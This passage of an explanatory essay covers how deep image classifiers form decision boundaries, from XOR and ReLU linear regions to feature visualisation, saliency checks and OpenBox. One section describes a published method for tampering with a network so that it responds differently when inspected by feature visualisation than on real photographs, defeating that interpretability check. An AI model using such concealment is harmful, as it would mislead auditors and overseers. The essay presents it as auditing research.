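# Understandable decision boundaries in deep neural networks

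## What a decision boundary is, and what it means to understand one

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a kind of animal, or a patient's test results to "ill" or "healthy". Deep neural networks, which learn such a function from labelled examples, are the standard classifiers for images. Any such network divides the space of possible inputs into regions with different labels, and the surface where two regions meet is its decision boundary. The boundary determines how the network classifies every input, including ones nobody has tried. Running a network on one input is quick, but finding where its boundary lies and explaining why it lies there are much harder.

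A common small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The last layer outputs a score, or logit, for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the largest score. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the correct class usually has the largest score on the labelled examples.

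A first-layer unit in a digit network has one weight per pixel, so we can display its weights as a picture. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a University of Toronto lecture by Grosse, shows such pictures for some units in a layer of 256. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, use smaller sets of weights called filters, perhaps 3 × 3, and apply each filter at every position in the image.

Write f_i(x) for the score of class i on input x. The decision boundary between classes i and j is then the set of inputs on which the two scores are equal:

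B_ij = { x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) }

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* and add that the boundaries describe a classifier entirely. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) likewise holds that the structure of the boundary determines how well a classifier performs. Both statements are right about labels but leave out confidence, since two networks can share a boundary and differ in how far apart the scores lie on either side of it. With three or more classes, the formula also includes points where i and j tie but a third class outscores both. The predicted class does not change there, so only the part of B_ij where i and j share the top score matters.

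### What a straight boundary cannot do

The simplest classifier has a single layer, so each score is a weighted sum, f_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i. Setting two scores equal gives

(w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j) = 0

With two inputs, this is the equation of a straight line. In general, it describes a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space into two half-spaces.

A hyperplane cannot separate every pair of classes. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which has four points: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A point belongs to class 1 if exactly one of its coordinates is 1, and to class 0 otherwise. In *Linear Classifiers*, another lecture from the same course, Grosse gives a short proof that no line separates the two classes. Suppose a line put (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Each side is a half-space and therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole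 segment between any two of its points. So the segment from (0,1) to (1,0) lies on the first side, and the segment from (0,0) to (1,1) lies on the second. But both segments pass through (½, ½), which cannot be on both sides.

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, uses weights to explain why a linear model cannot compute XOR. The output has to rise with x2 when x1 is 0 and fall with x2 when x1 is 1, but a linear model has only one fixed weight for x2. The least-squares fit outputs 0.5 on all four points.

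Of the sixteen yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs, only XOR and its complement cannot be separated by a line. But linear classifiers also fail at a basic requirement of machine vision, recognising a pattern wherever it appears, as Grosse shows with an example he credits to Geoffrey Hinton. Two patterns, A and B, have the same number of black pixels, and each can be shifted to any position in the image, wrapping round at the edge. A linear classifier that recognises A in every position must also assign the average of all those shifted copies to A, again because half-spaces are convex. That average is a uniform grey, and the shifted copies of B average to the same grey. So no linear classifier working on raw pixels can tell A from B in all positions.

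Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their theorems covered only single-layer networks, but according to *The XOR Problem*, a university course chapter, the wider research community took them to apply to neural networks in general.

### What the nonlinearity adds

The obvious remedy is to add layers. By itself this achieves nothing. If the first layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the second applies W₂ and b₂ to the result, the output is

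W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is a single linear layer with weights W₂W₁. The same step absorbs a third layer, or a hundredth. However deep the stack, its boundaries are hyperplanes.

What prevents the collapse is a nonlinearity, a function that each unit applies to its sum before passing it on. The standard example is ReLU, max(0, z), which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU between the layers, one can no longer multiply the weight matrices together once and for all, because different units output zero for different inputs. *Deep Feedforward Networks* solves XOR with just two such units:

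f(x) = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

This gives 0 at (0,0), 1 at (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 − 2 = 0 at (1,1). If f(x) is the score of class 1 and 1 − f(x) is the score of class 0, the scores tie where f(x) = ½. From (0,0) to (1,1), f rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, crossing ½ twice. The decision boundary is therefore two parallel lines, x1 + x2 = ½ and x1 + x2 = 1½, and class 1 is the region between them.

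Another way to bend the boundary is to add an input by hand. Grosse adds the product x1·x2, after which a flat surface separates the four points. For instance, the function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 classifies all four correctly. It equals ½ exactly where x1 = ½ or x2 = ½, so its boundary in the original plane is a cross. Classifying the four points correctly doesn't determine where the boundary runs between them. Both models do so, but at (0.6, 0.6) the ReLU network outputs 0.8 and the product model outputs 0.48, so they put that point in different classes.

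Non-linear capacity is the range of boundary shapes that an architecture can represent. A stack of linear layers can represent only hyperplanes. Networks with ReLU or a similar nonlinearity can approximate any function as closely as one likes, but Grosse points out that they may need to be exponentially large. One textbook construction uses a separate hidden unit for every possible binary input, or 2^D units for D inputs, which is far too many for a 784-pixel image. In practice, the more useful measure is therefore the range of shapes that a network of feasible size can represent.

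How much this range helps depends on the task. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of clothing types in small greyscale photographs. For ankle boots against bags, logistic regression, a linear classifier, classified 99.7% of the test images correctly, which left a ReLU network almost no room to improve. For coats against pullovers, logistic regression reached 83.9%, and a network with only ten hidden units reached 86.8%.

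The difference looks larger on digits. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports 82.0% accuracy on MNIST for a method that compares each image with the average image of each digit, and 96.7% for a trained network with two hidden layers of 32 units. If "compares" means picking the average at the smallest squared distance, that method is a linear classifier too, with the average images as its weights. A linear classifier could have better weights than these, so the bend in the network's boundary accounts for only part of the gap. Removing the nonlinearity to make the boundary readable would lose that part of the accuracy.

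### Why the weights do not show the boundary

The two-unit XOR network has nine parameters, counting the zeros, and a person can follow all of them, but cannot read the decision boundary directly from them. The boundary consists of the lines x1 + x2 = ½ and x1 + x2 = 1½, and neither ½ nor 1½ appears among the weights and biases. The second hidden unit switches on along the line x1 + x2 = 1, but crossing that line does not change an input's class.

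Changing the output-layer weight of −2 to −1.5 moves the boundary line at 1½ to 2. Changing it to −1 removes that line. The line at ½ stays put in both cases. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the boundary exactly where it was. A weight's effect on the boundary depends on the other weights and on the part of the input space being considered.

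The small digit network with 96.7% accuracy has about 26,500 parameters that interact in this way. *MLDS* (2021), which presents a collection of thousands of trained networks for research on their weights, gives the usual number of parameters as thousands to hundreds of millions, and considers it "difficult to impossible" for a person to check a model from its parameters alone. The parameters' values are also a problem, because people chose the whole numbers in the XOR solution, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that training would not usually find such clean ones.

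Lillicrap and Kording argue instead in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that, for now, we understand neural networks best through their learning procedure. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and those lines are far easier to understand than the millions of weights that training produces. That may be true, but knowing the procedure is little help in understanding a particular boundary. Training with the same code produces one boundary on images of coats and pullovers and another on images of boots and bags, so a person can know the code thoroughly without knowing either boundary.

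### Four tests of "understandable"

A model can be understandable in one sense but not in another, and it is easy to show the first and then claim the second, so it helps to separate four tests. Two come from Chu and colleagues, who regard an interpretation as the features that define the decision boundary. An explanation has *exactness* if it is mathematically equivalent to the network, and so describes what the network computes. It has *consistency* if similar inputs get similar explanations. Two more tests can be added. An explanation has *readability* if a person can understand what its parts mean, and *predictability* if a person can use it to tell what the model will do with a new input.

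LIME is a popular tool that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple, readable model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The simple model does not match the network exactly. When Chu and colleagues compared their predictions on 600 test images from each clothing task, the two differed on boots and bags, and differed greatly on coats and pullovers. Some of the values LIME gave as probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

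Chu and colleagues' OpenBox method recovers the exact linear formula that a ReLU network applies to a given input. Its explanations are exact but often inconsistent. Only about half of the images had the same explanation as their nearest neighbour, although OpenBox still did much better here than LIME. This inconsistency is not a fault in OpenBox, because if a network switches formulas between two similar images, an exact explanation has to switch too. Consistency is also easy to achieve on its own, since a method could show the same picture for every input, but that picture would be worthless as an explanation.

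An exact description of a decision boundary can still be hard to read. On coats and pullovers, the features that OpenBox extracted from an ordinary network were accurate, but Chu and colleagues called them "cluttered". They then trained a second network under constraints that favour non-negative and mostly zero weights. Its features picked out the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulder of the pullover, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, only slightly below the first network's 86.8%. The evidence that these features are more readable is the researchers' own reading of the pictures.

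Each of the 784 weights in a linear image classifier is easy to understand: it is how much the score for "coat" changes as one pixel gets brighter. But nobody can multiply 784 pixel values by their weights and add up the results in their head, so even someone who has read every weight has to guess how the classifier will label a close case.

People can also predict a network's outputs without knowing anything about the network, which makes predictability hard to measure. Someone who reads digits well can predict the 96.7% network's output on roughly 96.7% of the test images just by reading the digit. An explanation should be credited only for improving on that guess, and most of the possible improvement is on inputs the network gets wrong. User studies that ask people to guess a model's output have to allow for this.

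### Explaining a finished network, or building one that explains itself

LIME and OpenBox produce post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a network that has already been trained without explanation in mind. The alternative is built-in interpretability, where the architecture or the training makes the model's own computation serve as the explanation.

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose that interpretability is built in if the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Their survey covers language models, but the criterion applies equally well to image classifiers. The weights of a linear classifier meet it, but the simple model that LIME fits does not, because deleting that model leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

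Gao and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods all rely on approximations, which leave a gap between the explanation and the network's computation. This is a fair criticism of LIME, but it is too strong for post-hoc methods in general. OpenBox also starts from a trained network, and it reproduces the network's outputs exactly, at least when the activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. The term "post-hoc" therefore means only that the explanation is produced after training, and such an explanation can be approximate or exact.

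Gao and colleagues note that models built to be transparent have historically lacked expressive power, and that some recent hybrids regain it by adding a side channel, through which information reaches the output without passing through the readable parts. The survey still counts these hybrids as built-in designs, though they give up some fidelity for performance. Because of the side channel, a person can read every named part correctly and still be wrong about which side of the decision boundary an input falls on.

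## What pictures of filters and weights show, and what they leave out

The most direct way to look inside a trained image classifier is to display its weights. This is easy for the first layer of the digit network, where each unit has one weight per pixel. We can show a unit's weights as a picture, with bright squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. The unit's weighted sum is large for images that are bright where this picture is bright and dark where it is dark.

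First-layer filters in a convolutional network are just as easy to display. A 7 × 7 filter for colour photographs has a red, a green and a blue weight at each position, so it can be shown as a small coloured patch. Many of these patches look like edges or stripes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understand single units in nine vision networks. They left out the first convolution layers because people can interpret those filters by looking at them.

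The weights of a second-layer filter multiply the outputs of first-layer units instead of pixels. If the first layer has 64 filters, a 3 × 3 filter in the second has 64 weights at each of its nine positions, which can't all be shown as the colour of one square. We could draw them as 64 small grey grids, each showing how much weight the unit gives to one first-layer feature, such as a diagonal edge, at each position, but to interpret the grids we would already have to know what all 64 first-layer units respond to. To interpret third-layer weights, we would have to know what the second-layer units respond to. We could multiply the layers' weights together to get pixel weights only if there were no ReLU in between.

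### Searching for a unit's preferred input

Erhan and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2009. Their method, activation maximisation, ignores the weights' appearance and searches for an image that makes the unit's output as large as possible. Write a(x) for the output, or activation, of the chosen unit on input x. The goal is to find

x* = argmax_x a(x)

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out the usual search. It starts from some image, typically random noise. With the network's weights held fixed, it computes the gradient of a(x) with respect to the pixels, which tells how much the activation would rise if each pixel got slightly brighter. Then it moves all the pixels a small step in that direction,

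x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size, and repeats this for a set number of steps. The final image is a feature visualisation, a picture of the unit's preferred input. The search is only sure to climb towards a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

For a first-layer unit, the sum before the ReLU is w·x + b, and its gradient is w for every image. Each step of activation maximisation therefore adds a faint copy of the filter to the starting noise, until the picture looks like the filter. In the first layer, where both methods work, activation maximisation thus produces much the same picture as displaying the filter directly. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as the image changes, because different ReLUs switch on and off.

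The plain version tends to find noisy images that strongly activate the unit but don't look like anything. Researchers therefore add a regulariser R(x), a penalty for unnatural images, and maximise a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many also shift and rotate the image at random during the search. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a newer method, MACO, which treats the image as a sum of waves. MACO fixes the strength of each wave to keep the image close to natural ones, so the search changes only where the crests fall. These measures make much better pictures, but part of what we see comes from the regulariser. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises the same worry about hand-designed regularisers.

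### Why the pictures do not fix the boundary

Different weights can give exactly the same function. If we swap two units in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's output doesn't change. A layer of 32 units has 32! orderings, so the digit network, which has two such layers, has about 7 × 10^70 equivalent versions. Rescaling adds infinitely many more, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any c > 0. Rescaling a unit of the XOR network by 10 didn't move its boundary, and any other positive factor would have worked too.

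This only shows that the boundary doesn't determine the weights. Pictures of the weights can also fail to determine the boundary. Displays commonly stretch every filter to run from black to white, which discards the filter's scale. In the XOR network from the previous section, f(x) = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), doubling only the second unit's incoming weights and bias leaves the picture of its filter unchanged but moves the upper boundary line from x1 + x2 = 1½ to x1 + x2 = 1⅙.

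A more serious problem with activation maximisation is that it doesn't show how the network combines its units. In the same network, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, both hidden units reach their maximum at (1,1). They therefore get the same picture, and (1,1) isn't in class 1. The pictures don't show that class 1 is a band through the middle of the square, because the band comes from the output weights, 1 and −2, which combine the two units.

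As we saw, changing the −2 to −1.5 moves the upper line to x1 + x2 = 2. The point (0.8, 0.9) changes class because its score rises from 0.3 to 0.65. The hidden units are unchanged, so their pictures are too. A picture of the output's preferred input doesn't show the difference either, because in both networks f reaches its maximum of 1 along the line x1 + x2 = 1. So we could have the preferred input of every unit, including the output, and still not know which of the two boundaries the network has.

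The pictures tell us little about the decision boundary because they show extremes, while the boundary lies where two scores are tied. For example, an image that maximises the score for "coat" tells us little about which images tie between "coat" and "pullover". The network may not even classify that image as a coat, because the search maximises only the "coat" score and the "pullover" score may be higher. Chu and colleagues objected that analysing a network neuron by neuron gives little quantitative information about its overall mechanism, so they computed the network's linear formulas exactly instead.

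### A visualisation that shows the wrong thing

The XOR pictures are at least correct about each unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can also be wrong about the unit itself. They worked with InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Take two units in its last layer, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the images that arise during activation maximisation. This is an easy distinction, because those images start as noise and never come to look like photographs. A new unit A then computes

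A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is at least as large as D and F ever get. On a photograph E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. Anyone who visualises A gets a picture of a donut, but on photographs A responds only to feathers.

By copying this circuit for every unit in the last layer, they shuffled all the layer's pictures, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a fixed pattern. A different method gave all 512 units in one layer of the ResNet-50 network nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy.

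All of this requires someone to tamper with the network, which Geirhos and colleagues concede may rarely happen. Tampering should still worry an auditor judging a network that somebody else trained. For everyone else, it matters more whether the pictures also mislead in networks nobody has tampered with.

To find out, they made pictures for last-layer units of an unmodified InceptionV1 and fed the pictures back into the network. If the picture for "cat" depicts what the network uses in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as those photographs do. They measured this similarity with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The pictures scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last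 third. Photographs from another collection, which has no ImageNet classes, were much more similar to others of their own class through most of the network, so an ordinary change of subject matter doesn't account for the result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad claim to base on ten classes in a single network. But they tested last-layer units, where we already know which class each unit represents, so we would expect the method to do well.

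### What the extremes can guarantee

*Don't trust your eyes* also contains a theorem about how much a person could learn from a unit's extremes, even if a search found them perfectly. Let f be the unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, on inputs whose coordinates also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a person knows the inputs at which f is largest and smallest, and its values there, f_max and f_min. The person may use any rule to predict f on all other inputs.

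A rule that guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, everywhere is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every rule and every f, there is another function f′ with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range somewhere. This holds for neural networks, even if the person knows that f is piecewise linear or monotonic.

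A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose two functions have the same minimum value at 0 and the same maximum value at 1. One stays at the minimum until ½ and then climbs to the maximum, while the other reaches the maximum by ½ and stays there. At ½ their values differ by the full range, so any guess there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

A second theorem covers the easier task of telling whether f(x) is closer to f_max or to f_min. Again, no rule can guarantee success, and this result matters most for decision boundaries. Suppose f is the probability that a two-class network assigns to "coat", and ranges from 0 to 1. Then f(x) is closer to the maximum when it is above ½, which puts x on the coat side of the boundary. So even with perfect pictures of the most and least coat-like inputs, we have no guaranteed way to tell which side another garment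 falls on.

Stronger assumptions about f give guarantees. If f is a linear function of a single input, its two extremes determine it. If we know a low enough limit on how steeply f can change, the extremes can be enough for at least the easier task. But a deep image classifier has thousands of inputs, and its scores can change steeply.

The theorems are worst-case results. They prove that a misleading f′ exists, and the examples in the proof are simple functions that a network could easily represent. They don't establish how often training produces one, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. Ordinary training may mostly produce units whose pictures are good guides.

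### Do the pictures help people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, had already tested this on people. Participants saw some reference images that activate a unit in InceptionV1 very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. With synthetic reference images, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. Photographs also helped more than synthetic images in a second experiment with 23 participants, and people who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't.

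Visualisations therefore tell people something about a unit, but photographs from the dataset tell them more. Borowski and colleagues also made the task as easy as they could, by picking the two photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, covered a patch in a different place on each, and asked 323 crowd workers which copy activates the unit more. Knowing which part of the photograph the unit responds to helps with this task. Workers with no reference images got 60% right, while those with visualisations and those with photographs both got about 67%. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scores 63%.

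The larger study from 2023 collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units. In all nine networks, photographs helped people more than visualisations did. With photographs, people scored around 80%, but their scores fell sharply when the two images to choose between were less extreme. Zimmermann and colleagues found no network whose units were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the oldest of the nine.

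Even those scores now look too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-choice task but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches). They could rule out the wrong answer from what the unit does not respond to. Measured against these baselines, the transformer's units are easier to understand than ResNet-50's, which reverses the earlier ranking.

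Colin and colleagues then dropped the two-choice format in their own study, in which 377 people either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to appear or described the feature in words. The features came from six vision transformers. Each feature was a combination of units, extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of many features, only a few of them active at once. People placed the features of an ordinary supervised network more accurately than those of four widely used general-purpose models of the same size. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, one of those four, but least accurate when clicking on where its features would appear. This is a good reason to distrust studies that measure readability by asking people whether they understood.

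No participant in these experiments had to predict the class. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats an explanation of a unit as good if it describes which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. A person could have such an explanation for every unit, score 100% on all these tasks, and still not know how later layers weigh the units against each other.

### Saliency maps and random weights

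Saliency maps relate more directly to the decision. A saliency map marks the pixels in one image that matter most to one class score, for example by displaying the score's gradient with respect to each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing such maps by replacing the trained weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. In a deep network, they randomised layers cumulatively until no trained weights remained, and also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the rest intact. A map that stays the same throughout cannot show anything the network learned.

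The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found the maps from two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, to be independent of the network's weights. Such maps can still look convincing because they trace the edges in a photograph, which don't depend on the weights.

Later work complicated the verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that doesn't modify gradients during backpropagation does respond when the weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. On specially made images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed the check.

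Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new transformer, which change a good deal when the weights are randomised. This is weak evidence that the maps are correct, because a map that marks the wrong pixels also passes if those pixels change with the weights. Even a correct map shows only which pixels the score is sensitive to at a single image, not how far they would have to change before the image crossed the boundary.

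### The reply from circuit analysis

Olah and colleagues, who made feature visualisation popular, wrote in 2017 that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and described it as one building block among several. In circuit analysis, the pictures serve as labels for the units. Once we know roughly what the units in one layer respond to, we can interpret the grids of weights leading into the next layer and follow the computation from unit to unit.

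The best-known example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, a family of units that each respond to curved edges in one orientation. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues checked the pictures of these units against photographs and against artificial curves drawn at controlled angles. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they traced the weights and found that a curve detector has positive weights from earlier line and curve detectors whose orientation fits its curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. They then built a small replacement network with weights set by hand to follow this description, and it also detected curves.

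This is much better evidence than a picture, because a network built from a wrong description wouldn't have worked. It also shows how later layers combine the units, which pictures leave out, but only for layers up to the middle of the network. Further layers then mix the curve detectors' outputs with those of units for colours, textures and parts of objects, and the class scores come only at the end. The curve circuit explains how the network finds a curve but not how that curve affects any class score, so it doesn't show where the boundary between any two of the 1,000 classes lies.

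The method is hard to extend because the labels become less reliable. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks often contain units that respond to several unrelated things, and no single label fits such a unit. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find parts that each fit a single label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes checking each label by constructing inputs that contain the supposed concept and seeing whether the unit responds. A network whose layers were designed to have readable weights might need fewer of these checks.

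*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations* starts from a particular prediction, picks out the units that contribute to it, and searches for one image that maximises the sum of their activations. This ties the picture to a decision, but every chosen unit counts equally in the sum. In the network, each unit has its own weight in the class score, and the position of the boundary depends on those weights.

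## Computing the boundary of a ReLU network exactly

Pictures of filters don't show how the units combine. In a ReLU network we can calculate this exactly, because each unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we know which units output zero for a given input, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication and addition.

### One linear formula per region

Take a network with two hidden layers and feed it an input x. Give every hidden unit a gate, equal to 1 if the unit's sum is positive and 0 if it isn't. Write the first layer's gates along the diagonal of a matrix D₁, with zeros everywhere else, and the second layer's gates along the diagonal of D₂. On this input, applying ReLU to a layer's sums is the same as multiplying them by its gate matrix, so the class scores are

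f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Ax + c, with

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

A stack of purely linear layers collapses into a single linear layer in the same way, so the extra layers add no expressive power. In a ReLU network, however, A and c depend on the gates. All inputs with the same pattern of gates share the same A and c and form a linear region.

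Chu and colleagues prove that such a region has flat sides by working through the layers. A first-layer unit is on where w·x + b > 0, which is a half-space. If we hold the first layer's gates fixed, the sum in a second-layer unit is also a linear function of x, so its gate defines a half-space too, and the same holds for each later layer. The region is the overlap of all these half-spaces, so it is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

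Inside one region, the scores of classes i and j tie where

(A_i − A_j)·x + (c_i − c_j) = 0

Here A_i is the row of A for class i. The equation describes a hyperplane, but only the part inside the region belongs to the decision boundary, because the formula doesn't hold elsewhere. The hyperplane may also miss the region. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) states as a theorem that the boundary of a two-class network is the union of these flat pieces over all the linear regions.

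The pieces of the boundary meet at the edges of the regions. Suppose that crossing from one region into the next switches on a single unit, whose sum is u(x). The unit now contributes some multiple of u(x), so the difference between the two scores changes from g(x) to g(x) + λ·u(x). Since u(x) is zero on the surface where the unit switches, the two formulas agree there, and a boundary that reaches this surface continues on the other side without a gap, usually in a new direction. Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, derives this formula for the surfaces where deeper units switch, and gets λ by multiplying the weights between the two units. The same algebra gives the bends in the decision boundary.

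A small example shows the bends:

g(x) = max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − 1

Where both inputs are positive, the boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1. Where only x2 is negative, the second unit is off and the boundary is x1 = 1. Where only x1 is negative, the first unit is off and the boundary is x2 = 1. Where both inputs are negative, g is −1 everywhere, so there is no boundary. The boundary therefore has three straight pieces, with corners at (1,0) and (0,1), the points where it meets a unit's switching line.

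In deeper networks the switching surfaces bend as well. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows an example with two inputs, three units in the first layer and one in the second. The three first-layer lines cut the plane into seven regions. The second-layer unit switches along six segments, one in each region except the central one, which together form a closed ring that no single hyperplane could produce. The difference between two class scores behaves like one more unit at the end of the network, so a decision boundary can also close on itself or consist of separate parts.

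### The XOR network in full

The XOR network from the first section gives class 1 where its output is above ½. Subtracting ½ puts the boundary at zero:

g(x) = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) − ½

Two gates could make four patterns, but the second unit can't be on while the first is off, so there are only three regions.

| Region | Units on | Formula for g | Boundary in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
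| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | none | −½ | none |
| 0 < x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | first | x1 + x2 − ½ | x1 + x2 = ½ |
| x1 + x2 > 1 | both | 1½ − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 = 1½ |

The last formula comes from adding the first unit's weights (1,1) to −2 times the second unit's weights, also (1,1), which gives (−1,−1).

Both hidden units have the same incoming weights and differ only in their bias, so pictures of their filters would look identical. One unit switches on at the line x1 + x2 = 0 and the other at x1 + x2 = 1, and neither line is part of the boundary. The boundary lines are parallel to these two lines, so they never cross them and never bend.

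The network also shows how exact explanations can be inconsistent, since two nearby points can have opposite explanations that are both correct. The points (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) both belong to class 1, and both have g = 0.4. A is (1,1) at the first point, so raising either input raises the score, but it is (−1,−1) at the second, so raising either input lowers the score.

### OpenBox: formulas for the regions that contain data

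OpenBox applies this algebra to the training set. It runs the network on each training input and records the gate pattern. If the pattern is new, it computes A and c, along with the inequalities that define the region. It doesn't search for regions without training data, but it can compute the formula for such a region when a new input falls into one.

The resulting lists are short. For the boots-and-bags network, which has ten hidden units, OpenBox found 78 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. For coats and pullovers it found 23. A third network, with two inputs and 22 hidden units, had 266 regions, although about 4.2 million patterns were possible. Chu and colleagues attribute the small numbers to how heavily a deeper unit's on/off state depends on which earlier units are on.

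Training with non-negative and sparse weights, which had made the coat and pullover features easier to read, also shortened the lists further, to 3 regions for boots and bags and 18 for coats and pullovers. One of those 18 regions contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier got 89.4% of them right. Chu and colleagues compare this to "divide and conquer" because a few difficult images fall into regions of their own, so one linear classifier can separate the rest better.

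A simpler explanation also fits these numbers. If we applied that one linear classifier to all 8,000 images, it would be right on about 88.0% of them, even if it got each of the other 126 wrong. Logistic regression, which is also linear, was right on only 84.7%. So the network found a better linear classifier than logistic regression did, and at least part of its lead on the training images comes from that rather than from bending the boundary.

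The constraints hurt logistic regression far more than the network. On coats and pullovers, logistic regression with non-negative and sparse weights got 69.8% of the test images right, or 79.1% with the two labels swapped, against 86.7% for the constrained network. This is probably because logistic regression has a single score, so with non-negative weights a bright pixel can only count towards one of the classes. The network has a score for each class, so a pixel can count towards either.

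Exactness also helped in a test that didn't require anyone to interpret a picture. Chu and colleagues took 600 test images from each task and blacked out the pixels that OpenBox or LIME gave the largest weights. For the same number of pixels, OpenBox's choices changed the constrained network's probabilities more than LIME's and flipped more labels. They also used the formulas to explain individual mistakes, such as a coat with a scattered mosaic pattern that matched more of the pullover features. Such explanations are easy to accept once we know the mistake, but the paper didn't test whether people could use the features to predict new ones.

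### SplineCam: the whole boundary on a slice

OpenBox gives the formula around each image but doesn't map the boundary between images. SplineCam does, on a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space. Three images are enough to determine a slice. Humayun and colleagues start from a polygon on it, such as a square, and then cut it up layer by layer:

1. Each first-layer unit switches along a straight line across the slice. SplineCam computes every point where two of these lines cross, or where a line meets the polygon's edge.
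2. It sorts the crossings along each line and joins neighbouring ones, which gives a network of edges. A breadth-first search then finds the smallest loops, which are the regions so far. The search uses every inner edge twice, because there is a region on either side of it.
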